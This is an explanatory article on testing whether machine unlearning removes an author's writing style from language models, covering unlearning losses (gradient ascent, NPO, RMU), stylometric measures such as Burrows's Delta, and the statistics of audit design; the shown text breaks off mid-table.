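# Using stylometric authorship attribution to test whether erased capabilities really disappear

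## What unlearning and concept erasure do, and what stylometry measures

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen data or knowledge. Concept erasure is narrower and removes a single concept, such as one artist's style, from a model's outputs or internal representations. Stylometry, a much older discipline, measures writing style statistically and is best known for identifying who wrote an anonymous or disputed text. It relies on the observation that authors write in fairly consistent ways (Programming Historian, 2018).

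A developer might train a language model on a novelist's books, receive a complaint, and apply an unlearning method that stops the model from producing the novelist's sentences. An auditor must then decide whether the model has lost the ability to write like the novelist or has only stopped showing it. Counting reproduced sentences can't answer this, because the count can fall to zero whether the model refuses, changes the subject, or has really lost the ability. Stylometry might do better, because it can detect the novelist's habits in sentences the novelist never wrote.

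*SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, traces much of the demand for unlearning to the European right to erasure of personal data and to copyright suits such as the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Retraining a large model from scratch without the disputed data would answer each request, but it is prohibitively expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to adjust the existing model.

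### The retrained reference model

A strict definition of success exists. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, start from a training set $D$ and a forget set $F$, the part of $D$ whose influence the developer wants to remove. Everything else is the retain set, $R$. An unlearning procedure takes the original model and the forget set and returns a new model $\Theta'$. It succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau ,$$

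where $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the definition compares the distributions $\mathcal{L}$ of models that the two procedures yield. The distance can concern the weights or only the models' behaviour on some set of prompts. $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference model, and it fixes what an auditor should expect to find.

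The TOFU benchmark makes this comparison using 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Experimenters fine-tune one model on all 200 profiles and then unlearn 1, 5 or 10% of them. They train a second model without those profiles. A statistical test compares how the two models rate correct answers against incorrect ones. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats a p-value above 0.05, meaning that the test finds no significant difference between the models, as evidence of meaningful forgetting. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about the forgotten profiles would seem to have forgotten them if the only measure were how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. It would still differ from the second model, which guesses and is sometimes partly right.

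Retraining is an awkward standard for style, however. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond their examples. Similarly, reviews that quote a novelist, parodies of her, and work by her imitators may all be in the retain set, and a model trained on these alone may write a passable pastiche. Some resemblance to the author therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed. The evidence of failure is residual capability, meaning whatever the unlearned model can still do with the target beyond what the retrained reference model can do.

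Deleting a set of books also differs from deleting their author's style. The style is a pattern found in those books and beyond them, and Bogen and colleagues argue that retraining cannot target such patterns directly. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the two goals data-level and knowledge-level unlearning, and lists authorial style among the learned behaviours that regulation or ethics may require a developer to eliminate. Yoon and colleagues would not call the second goal unlearning, but a policy about what a model may produce. For an auditor, the baseline matters more than the terminology. An auditor can test whether the books were removed by comparing the model with the retrained reference, but testing whether the style was removed requires a stated limit on resemblance, which even a retrained model might exceed.

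A retrained reference is unlikely to exist for the largest models. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set. The checkpoint suits experiments in which researchers fine-tune a model on an author's work and then make it unlearn that author. If the author is famous, though, the checkpoint's training data probably already included the books.

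### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a capability from showing in a model's outputs but leaves it in the model, while removal takes it out. Suppression may be enough for a developer who only wants to keep certain passages off users' screens, but it is not enough for one who promises that the training data no longer has any influence, or who publishes the weights for others to modify.

Researchers disagree about how to classify unlearning methods. Ren and colleagues classify them by intention. They count gradient ascent and its descendant NPO as removal, because both are meant to run training backwards, and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify methods by what each one directly changes, so they count gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations. Yoon and colleagues' classification is the safer guide for an audit,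 since Ren and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees removal by gradient ascent and no direct experiment has shown it. Ren and colleagues also describe a case from TOFU in which a model treated with gradient ascent gave invented answers to the full questions but could still produce the correct answer when prompted with only part of a question.

Work on image classifiers also suggests that unlearning can suppress information without deleting it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into separate features, to find the features of an erased class in a classifier's middle layers, and then steered those features while the classifier ran. The study reports high rates of restoration for most of the methods, which means that the information had survived and only the final decision had changed.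 This result applies to language models only by analogy, because an author's style may not sit in a handful of features as an image class does. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies how networks suppress one of two entangled features, distinguishes three outcomes that need separate measurements: the network's output for a feature can shrink, a readout can still recover the feature, and the feature's contribution inside the network can weaken.

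### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

A language model learns by making its training text more probable. Gradient ascent applies the same procedure to the forget set with the sign reversed, so that the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, and so neither does this loss. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the push on an example stays about as strong after the model has already unlearned it. On TOFU the consequence was what they call catastrophic collapse: the model's general ability fell quickly to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Developers usually add a second term to hold the model in place,

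$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}},$$

in which the retain term is either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions there.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. Write $\pi_0$ for the original model, before any unlearning. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

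which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}} .$$

At the start the two models are identical and $W$ equals 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, the weight drops to 0.18 once the model gives a passage a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth, so the method in effect leaves a passage alone once it is improbable enough. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression that a model's drift from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. When they unlearned 10% of TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tried that both passed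 the 0.05 threshold and kept most of the model's general ability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves output probabilities aside and works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project to measure and reduce knowledge useful for building weapons. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, slightly simplified, the loss is

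$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets the target's distance along $u$. The first term pushes activations for forget-set text toward this meaningless target, and the second keeps activations for retain-set text close to their original values. An earlier version of the method used a meaningful direction instead, calculated as the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that the random target lowers the model's confidence in its next word, which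 leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. It also found that the forgetting term fails to converge where the activations' norm is larger than $c$, which makes the method less effective in middle and late layers.

None of these losses contains a term for style. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the passages in the forget set, and RMU scrambles the model's response to text that resembles them. A request for a new scene in the author's style, on a subject the author never wrote about, differs from both kinds of text. Only measurement can show whether unlearning also affects how the model responds to such a request.

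### Three ways of measuring style

Stylometrists work on two main tasks. In authorship attribution, they pick the most likely author from a list, and in authorship verification, they decide whether two texts share an author. The methods for both fall into three broad families.

The oldest family compares how often texts use common words. Its standard measure is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. The analyst takes the $n$ most frequent words in a collection and converts each text's rate of use, $f_i$, into a z-score, the number of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ by which the text departs from the collection's average $\mu_i$. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

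$$z_i(T)=\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad \Delta(T,T')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|z_i(T)-z_i(T')\big| .$$

Stein and Argamon (2006) explain in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the candidate with the lowest Delta is the attributed author. They also show that the average cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, so the collection affects the result only through the standard deviations. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) found in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* that without the division by $\sigma_i$, words below about the hundredth rank hardly affect the outcome, because "the" and "and" are so much more frequent than everything else.

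For example, a disputed text might use "the" half a standard deviation more often than average, "of" one standard deviation less often, and "and" slightly more often.

| Word | Disputed text | Author A | Author B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| of | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean (Delta) | | | | 0.23 | 1.13 |

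Author A is by far the closer candidate. Three words are far too few for a real case. Wang's survey of the field, *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2023, revised 2026), reports that most measures of this type work best with 1,000 to 2,000 words. The rule also selects a candidate even when none of them wrote the text.

A variant called Cosine Delta replaces the mean difference with the angle between the two lists of z-scores. Evert and colleagues found it consistently better at grouping novels by author. Suppose the disputed text comes from a model, and unlearning halves each of its z-scores, to 0.25, −0.5 and 0.1. Its Delta from author A rises from 0.23 to 0.38, which looks like partial forgetting, but the angle does not change because all the z-scores shrink by the same proportion. An auditor should therefore use the angle to check whether a trace of the style remains, and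 also look at Delta to check whether the style has weakened.

The second family uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. In the classic arrangement an analyst trains one model per candidate and attributes the text to the author whose model predicts it best, that is, with the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). Training a model for every author is expensive. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, avoid it with a single general model. They first have a model rewrite each text in neutral prose. They then show the scoring model one pair, text $t_1$ beside its neutral version $N(t_1)$, followed by the neutral version of a second text, and record how probable the model finds the real second text:

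$$\mathrm{OSST}(t_2\mid t_1)=\log P\big[t_2\mid N(t_2);\,t_1,N(t_1)\big].$$

The neutral version supplies the content, so a high score suggests that the first text was useful as an example of style. An auditor could use this kind of method to score the unlearned model's writing with an outside model, or to score the author's real prose with the unlearned model. The second use needs care with NPO, which trains the model to assign lower probabilities to the text in the forget set, so a low score on that text only confirms that the training did what its loss function specifies.

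The third family is learned style embeddings. A neural network maps each text to a list of numbers, and training pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. The network also works on authors who were not in its training data, which suits an audit of a little-known writer. But authors differ in subject as well as style, and the network can learn either. Wang reports a test by Wegmann and colleagues of whether an embedding places a text nearer to one with the same style or to one with the same content. An embedding trained without any control for content scored 0.24, and one trained to separate people within the same conversation scored 0.42. Guessing would give 0.50, so both leaned towards content. Word counts have some of the same problem, since four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic in a Greek newspaper corpus that Wang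 also cites.

### Production, recognition and trace tests

These measures can serve three different kinds of test on an unlearned model, and a positive result means something different in each.

A production test checks whether the model can still write or draw in the erased style. The auditor gives the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference the same prompts, and measures how close each one's output is to the author's genuine work. If the unlearned model's prose is closer to the author's than the reference's is, by more than chance would explain, the model has a residual capability. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a model that has only suppressed the style could produce the same result as one that has lost it. Nobody appears to have published a production test that applies a classical measure such as Delta to an unlearned language model. The available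 evidence comes from related methods, including AI judges, image classifiers, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations.

In a recognition test, the auditor shows the model a passage and checks whether it can tell that the erased author wrote it. If it can, the model still holds information linking the passage to the author, but it may not be able to write such a passage, just as many readers can identify a page of Henry James but could not write one. The passage must not reveal the author through a character's name or a familiar plot. The auditor still needs to compare the result with the retrained reference's, because the reference may also recognise a much-quoted author.

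A trace test checks whether a model has been through unlearning, regardless of what it still knows. Complete removal of the target could still leave a trace, such as odd or incoherent replies to certain prompts, while light suppression could leave almost none. An auditor can therefore use the test to detect that somebody has altered a model, but not to measure how much of the author survived. To find capabilities that no prompt brings out, researchers also use relearning tests, in which they train the unlearned model briefly and see how much returns.

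### How style and knowledge come apart

Yoon and colleagues note that an instruction to forget Stephen King is ambiguous, since it could cover biographical facts, his works, quotations, or discussion of the adaptations. It could also cover his writing style, and elsewhere they count persistent stylistic habits among "derived capabilities", behaviours that come from the forget set but extend beyond its examples. A model can lose one of these possible targets and keep another because they depend on different parts of the text. Plots and biographies depend on rare words such as names, places and dates, while style, at least as Delta measures it, lies mostly in very common words.

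Some unlearning methods widen this gap deliberately. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that the author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988. Plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in it, including "was born in", which harms the model's general ability for no benefit. Newer methods score the tokens first and apply gradient ascent only to those that carry the sensitive information. This is an improvement for facts, but it leaves the ordinary words, and hence much of what a stylometrist counts, out of the unlearning.

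In their TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that a moderate retain term improved forgetting as well as general ability. They suggest that it helped the model preserve answer templates and linguistic structures while NPO made it forget particular facts. The output kept the right form but contained the wrong names. This is the correct outcome in TOFU because GPT-4 wrote all 200 profiles, so the retrained reference model was trained on the same phrasing in the profiles that remain. It would be a failure for a novelist whose voice occurs mainly in the forget set. The model would still reproduce her rhythm after losing her plots, and it would pass a test made up of questions about the plots.

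Conversely, a model can lose an author's style but still know the stories, and for well-known books this may be the correct result of unlearning. Encyclopaedias, reviews and study guides retell the plots of famous novels in their own prose, so a reference model retrained without the novels would still learn the stories but would lack the main sample of the author's sentences. An auditor who marked the unlearned model down for knowing how a novel ends would be penalising it for something the reference model can also know.

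The standard measures of unlearning help little with either case. Jia and colleagues paired each of three language models with each of three forget sets, one of them a fantasy novel. For each pairing they built a surrogate set from text that the model becomes more confident about after light training on the forget set. They altered this text to lie further from the forget set in an embedding space, where a network represents each sentence as a list of numbers, while keeping it related in meaning. They then unlearned the forget sets with NPO and RMU. In 61.1% of the scenarios, the usual measures gave inconsistent results for the forget set and its surrogate, mostly rating the surrogate as less thoroughly unlearned. The surrogates test related content, and none of the measures assesses style separately. A production test of style would have to fix the subject matter, for example by asking every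 model to retell the same neutral passage in the author's manner, so that forgetting the plot would not be mistaken for losing the style.

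## How accurate authorship attribution is, and how large a test must be

Controlling for subject matter helps only if the measure of style can identify the author. With whole books and only a few candidates, attribution can be almost perfect. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2-type language model on each of eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. Each model started from random weights and was trained only on its own author's work, using 643,041 tokens (words or pieces of words) sampled from all of that author's books except one. Training stopped when the loss, the average negative log-probability per token, reached 3.0, which kept the eight models comparable. The researchers then ran each held-out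 book through all eight models and attributed it to the author whose model had the lowest loss. They repeated the experiment ten times, with a new random choice of held-out book and training sample each time, and every attribution was correct.

To find which features of a text identify its author, the researchers retrained the models on altered books. When they replaced every function word with a placeholder, leaving only content words, the models still clearly identified six of the eight authors. The figure was five with only function words and three with only parts of speech. The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant. Oddly, Austen was identifiable from her sequences of parts of speech but not from her function words, and Melville was identifiable only from the intact text.

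An auditor who chooses one kind of feature in advance could therefore miss an author whom another kind would identify, so the first step is to check the measure on genuine books by that author. A score that relies on content words can also fall merely because the model has forgotten the plot.

Stropkay and colleagues also tried their method on the disputed fifteenth Oz book, which appeared under Baum's name but which scholars now generally credit to Thompson. They trained models on each writer's undisputed Oz books, and the Thompson model predicted the disputed book better, which matches the scholars' view. Both writers' training texts were about Oz, so the setting alone can't explain the result. The same models also correctly attributed one non-Oz book by each writer.

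Few authors leave enough text to train a model on. Miralles-González and colleagues avoid that training with a one-shot score, which measures how much showing a general language model one passage as an example helps it predict the wording of another. For attribution, they average the score over all of a candidate's known passages and choose the candidate with the highest average. For verification, they score the two texts in both directions and subtract a baseline, because some texts are easier to predict than others regardless of who wrote them. They compute their better baseline by replacing the example with unrelated passages from the same collection.

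The attribution tests used data from PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions. The table shows the share of texts that each scoring model attributed correctly when the candidate list always included the true author. It also includes STAR, a learned style embedding, for comparison.

| Test set | Candidates | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
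| Corporate emails, 2011 | 26 or 72 | 22.6% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Fiction, 2012 | 3 to 14 | 44.1% | 60.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Fan fiction, 2018 | 5 to 20 | 52.2% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 62.7% |
| Fan fiction, 2019 | 9 | 72.4% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 76.1% |

Larger models did better on fiction but not on the emails, which the researchers blamed on noisy data. The 89% is impressive because they had cut every fan-fiction text to at most 384 tokens, roughly a printed page. Verification was harder, with a 24-billion-parameter model reaching an average F1 score of 74.9% across eleven test sets, compared with 70.2% for STAR. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure.

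### What lowers accuracy

The most obvious difficulty is length, because a language model's replies are often only a few hundred words long. Wang's survey cites Eder's finding that reliable attribution of English novels took samples of about 5,000 words, and that more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. In a newer German benchmark, F1 rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1.00 at 900, but these results aren't directly comparable because Eder tested attribution and the benchmark tests verification. No single minimum length suits every audit. An auditor can check whether the model's outputs are long enough by cutting the author's genuine prose to the same length and counting how often the measure still identifies it.

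Attribution can become much less accurate when the test texts differ from the training texts in topic or genre. In one experiment that Wang describes, 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. Attribution was 94% accurate on a topic absent from the training texts and 82% accurate on an absent genre. In another experiment, the researchers kept the same authors but swapped the fan-fiction worlds each one wrote about between training and testing. The accuracy of a simple classifier based on three-letter sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%, because it had learned features of the worlds as well as of the writers. The same problem can arise in an audit when the auditor asks for a neutral story in a novelist's manner and compares it with her novels, which differ from it in subject and perhaps in form. A low score may result from those differences rather than from erasure.

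The auditor should use reference texts on several topics, so that the profile depends less on any one subject. Wang cites an experiment in which training on several topics beat training on one in all 24 comparisons, with the amount of text held constant. The auditor should also set the decision threshold on texts of the same kind as the outputs. When Miralles-González and colleagues tuned their threshold on one data set and applied it to others, accuracy fell only a little for most pairs of data sets, but it fell sharply for one collection of fan fiction.

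Accuracy also falls as the number of candidate authors grows. Using three-letter sequences on a single corpus, Wang reports about 80% accuracy with two candidates and about 11% with 145. A newer neural encoder lost less accuracy, falling from 91% with ten candidates to 72% with 250.

The true author may also be missing from the list. When Miralles-González and colleagues allowed for this in the 2019 fan fiction, their largest attribution model dropped from 89.0% to 76.1%, and STAR from 76.1% to 59.4%. An audit of a language model always has this problem, because the model wrote the text and none of the human candidates did. A method that must choose a candidate will pick the erased novelist whenever she is the nearest one. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding the model's ordinary prose to the list as another candidate, or by using verification, which can reject every candidate.

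### Whether models can imitate authors in the first place

Even an accurate measure cannot be used to test erasure if the original model imitated the author poorly. There is some evidence that models can imitate famous authors. Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, asked three language models to rewrite each of 96 versions of a story about a Paris bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. A classifier trained on short letter sequences from the three authors' real books correctly identified 96.6% of unseen genuine excerpts. On the imitations, it chose the intended author 66.4% of the time, against one third by chance. The rate was 76.0% for Mistral Large, 67.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 55.9% for GPT-4o. The differences were larger for single authors, with the classifier recognising 84% of Mistral's Proust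 imitations but only 49% of GPT-4o's.

This design is close to what an audit needs. The subject stays the same across the three styles, and the prompt names the author and the book without quoting either, so the style has to come from the model's weights. Its weakness is that every text must be assigned to one of the three authors. A text can be labelled Proust just for being more like Proust than like Céline or Yourcenar, and long sentences might be enough for that.

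Everyday writers are harder to imitate. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another of their texts, and asked for a new text in the same style. The study covered 400 authors in four genres. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the table gives the share of texts for which an attribution model's top five guesses included the true author.

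| Genre | Genuine texts | Imitations with five samples | Summary only, no samples | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% | 10% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% | 3% |
| Forum posts | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% | 5% |

The high scores for imitated news articles mostly reflect subject matter rather than style. A model that had never seen a sentence by the journalist scored almost as well, because the summary alone revealed who usually covered the subject. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of style, and for news it is under five points. Separate verification models ranked the genres differently, accepting 66% of the imitated forum posts but only 21% of the blogs. Because the ranking depends on the measure, an auditor should choose the main measure before seeing any results.

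Newer models have done little better on a stricter test. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, picked the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent style, showed six language models three reviews by each, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They set the threshold at the distance that best separated pairs of human reviews by the same author from pairs by different authors. The share of reviews that passed was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2. These models date from late 2025, and current ones may be better.

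Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the sample reviews, compared with 58 exact matches between two sets of the reviewers' own work. Telling it not to copy reduced the number only to 690. Gradient ascent and NPO are designed to lower the probability of the passages a model might copy. If the original model scores well because it recites those passages, unlearning can cut its score sharply without removing its ability to imitate the author's style. The auditor should remove sentences that match the author's books before scoring either model.

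The experiments with everyday writers also put samples into the prompt, so they measure how well a model can pick up a style from examples. This makes them a poor test of erasure, because a model that had lost its knowledge of an author could still imitate the samples.

LLM impersonations do no better against specialised verification systems. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite texts to sound like particular people. They took the source and target texts from the same data set to keep the genre constant, and never asked the model to imitate a source text's own author. The impersonations failed to pass established verifiers. According to Wang's survey, some verifiers rejected them more reliably than real writing by a different person, because the model's vocabulary was more varied than a human's.

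A production test therefore needs a positive control, a case where the auditor knows that the capability is present and checks that the test detects it. Here the control is the original model, before unlearning, given the same prompts. If the verifier attributes 60% of the original model's imitations to the novelist and 6% of the unlearned model's, the model's output has changed. If it attributes 2% of the original's and none of the unlearned model's, the auditor has learned almost nothing, because the test could not detect the style when it was certainly there.

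Fine-tuning may produce a recognisable style where prompting alone doesn't. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, fine-tuned language models to write like Dickens, Austen, Twain, Louisa May Alcott and Melville when prompted with a single token for each. A detector trained on authentic sentences found the novelists' distinctive patterns in the output. An experimenter could fine-tune a model this way, confirm that the detector recognises the author, make the model unlearn the author's books and run the detector again.

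### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Suppose that a verifier catches 90% of the texts that are in an author's style and wrongly flags 5% of those that are not. An auditor collects 200 outputs from an unlearned model, and the verifier flags 16 of them, or 8%. This looks like a surviving trace of the style, but the verifier would flag about 10 even if the style had vanished completely. Write $p$ for the true share of outputs in the style, $s$ for the share of such outputs that the verifier catches, and $f$ for its false-alarm rate. The share it flags, $q$, mixes correct detections with false alarms:

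$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.08-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 0.035 .$$

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. The best estimate is that 3.5% of the outputs are in the author's style.

Sampling error makes the estimate very uncertain. If 16 of 200 outputs are flagged, the flagged share is 8% with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2% to 11.8%. The correction turns this into an interval from −0.9% to 8.0%. Since a share can't be negative, the result is compatible with anything from no surviving style to surviving style in 8% of outputs. False alarms alone would produce 16 or more flags in about 4% of such audits. An auditor who had committed in advance to a one-sided test at the 5% level would therefore conclude that some style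 remained, but one who chose the test after seeing the count could choose it to get either result.

That interval also assumes that the two error rates are exact. If the auditor had measured each of them on 200 texts, the corrected interval would widen to between −2.1% and 9.1%. Measuring the false-alarm rate on the wrong kind of text could cause a larger error. Developers usually calibrate verifiers on human writing, but Zeng and Nini's results suggest that some verifiers rarely mistake machine prose for a particular person's. With the same 16 flags, the estimated share of outputs in the style would be 7.9% if the true false-alarm rate for the model's ordinary prose were 1%, and zero if it were 8%.

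The auditor can avoid borrowed error rates by running the verifier on the retrained reference model and on the original model. The share of the original's capability that survived is then

$$\text{surviving share}=\frac{q_{\text{unlearned}}-q_{\text{reference}}}{q_{\text{original}}-q_{\text{reference}}} .$$

If the verifier flags 8% of the unlearned model's outputs, 5% of the reference's and 60% of the original's, about 5.5% of the original's excess over the reference remains. If it flagged only 7% of the original's outputs, the formula would give 150%, which is meaningless. The denominator, the original's excess over the reference, is the positive control. When it is close to zero, the audit fails however carefully the numerator is measured.

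### How many outputs to collect

An auditor who knew that the background rate was exactly 5% would need about 480 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting a flagged share of 8% at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided). If the auditor had to estimate the background rate from a reference model, the test would need a little over 1,000 outputs from each model. Larger differences take far fewer outputs to detect, so it helps to choose prompts that bring out the original model's best imitations.

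Sometimes a test produces no hits at all. If the true rate of hits is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. No hits in 200 outputs means, with 95% confidence, that the rate of hits is below about 1.5%. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs. The rule suits tests with practically no false alarms, such as a search for copied sentences or a verifier with a very strict threshold. The verifier in the example above would almost never return a clean sheet of 200, because its own false alarms would spoil it.

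The 1.5% bound applies to the rate of hits, but a verifier misses some outputs that are in the author's style. To bound the rate of outputs in that style, the auditor divides 1.5% by the share of them that the verifier catches. If it catches 90%, the bound rises to 1.7%. If it catches only 2.5%, the bound rises to 60%, so a model that writes in the author's style more than half the time could still produce 200 outputs without a hit.

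These figures also assume that the outputs are independent, but ten replies to one prompt are likely to resemble each other. If 200 outputs come from 20 prompts, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 71 independent outputs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.2% instead of 1.5%. The same caution applies to perfect scores in attribution research. Stropkay and colleagues made 80 attributions without an error, which by the rule would put the error rate below about 4%, but their corpus contained only six books by Twain, so the ten trials of his work must have reused some of them.

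Short texts are hard to attribute, so an auditor may prefer to join outputs together. Two hundred replies of 500 words make 20 samples of 5,000 words, the length that Eder found adequate for English novels. Each verdict becomes more reliable, but finding no hits in 20 samples only puts an upper bound of about 14% on the hit rate, and a style that appears in one reply out of ten may go undetected when that reply is joined with the other nine. Comparing the average style distance of the unlearned model's replies with that of a reference model's replies avoids some of this loss, because it uses every reply and not only those that cross a threshold. The comparison has to be between models because, in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, GPT 5.2's imitations were farther on average from the reviewers they were meant to copy (0.45) than a different person's genuine reviews were (0.37).

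## Two experiments on making language models forget works of fiction

Two groups of researchers have made language models forget works of fiction and then examined what remained. In June 2026, one group had an AI judge compare the models' writing with passages by Dutch authors. The other group, Jia and colleagues, unlearned a recent fantasy novel and applied standard measures of unlearning to the novel's fan fiction and to sentences derived from the novel. Neither group used a stylometric measure such as Delta or retrained a reference model, so both experiments provide only indirect evidence about style.

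Both experiments require distinguishing verbatim memory from stylistic memory. A model has verbatim memory of a book if it can reproduce the book's sentences, and stylistic memory if it can write new sentences that show the author's habits. NPO acts directly only on verbatim memory, so any effect on stylistic memory is a side effect. Evidence of stylistic memory has to come from new text, because a model may be able to recite an author's page without being able to write a new one in the same style.

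### Passages by eleven Dutch authors

The Dutch experiment used works published before 1900, about three by each of eleven authors of prose, drama and children's books. For each passage, the language model GPT-OSS-120B wrote a request that the passage could answer. The request asked for a scene, dialogue or monologue "in the style of" the work or its author, and mentioned characters, settings or events from the text. This produced about 500 pairs of requests and passages, each passage 200 to 800 tokens long. The model the researchers planned to train handled archaic Dutch badly, so they had GPT-OSS-120B and, for a minority of passages, GPT-4o-mini translate the text into modern Dutch and separately into English.

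They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, once on the Dutch pairs and once on the English ones. They used NPO to make each model forget roughly 130 of the pairs, with a retain term to protect the other 350 or so. The forget set contained every work in the collection by some authors, but only certain books by others.

The judge was GPT-5-nano, which followed a set of instructions called PSALM. The researchers derived PSALM from European copyright law, under which a text can infringe without copying sentences. It has separate evaluators for writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building, and four more for legal exceptions such as parody. The writing-style instructions are to compare two texts on vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, organisation and tone, giving the most weight to vocabulary and sentence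 structure and the least to tone. The judge then chooses one of five verdicts, each with a score: 0 for clearly different, 0.3 for somewhat different, 0.5 for moderately similar, 0.8 for very similar and 1.0 for near-identical.

The researchers also measured literal copying in three ways. They used the proportion of outputs that contained the whole source passage, along with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how many word sequences two texts share. The table gives average scores on the forget set, with the three copying measures combined into one figure. The ranges in the last column cover both languages.

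| Similarity to the source passage | Untouched model, English / Dutch | Fine-tuned, English / Dutch | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
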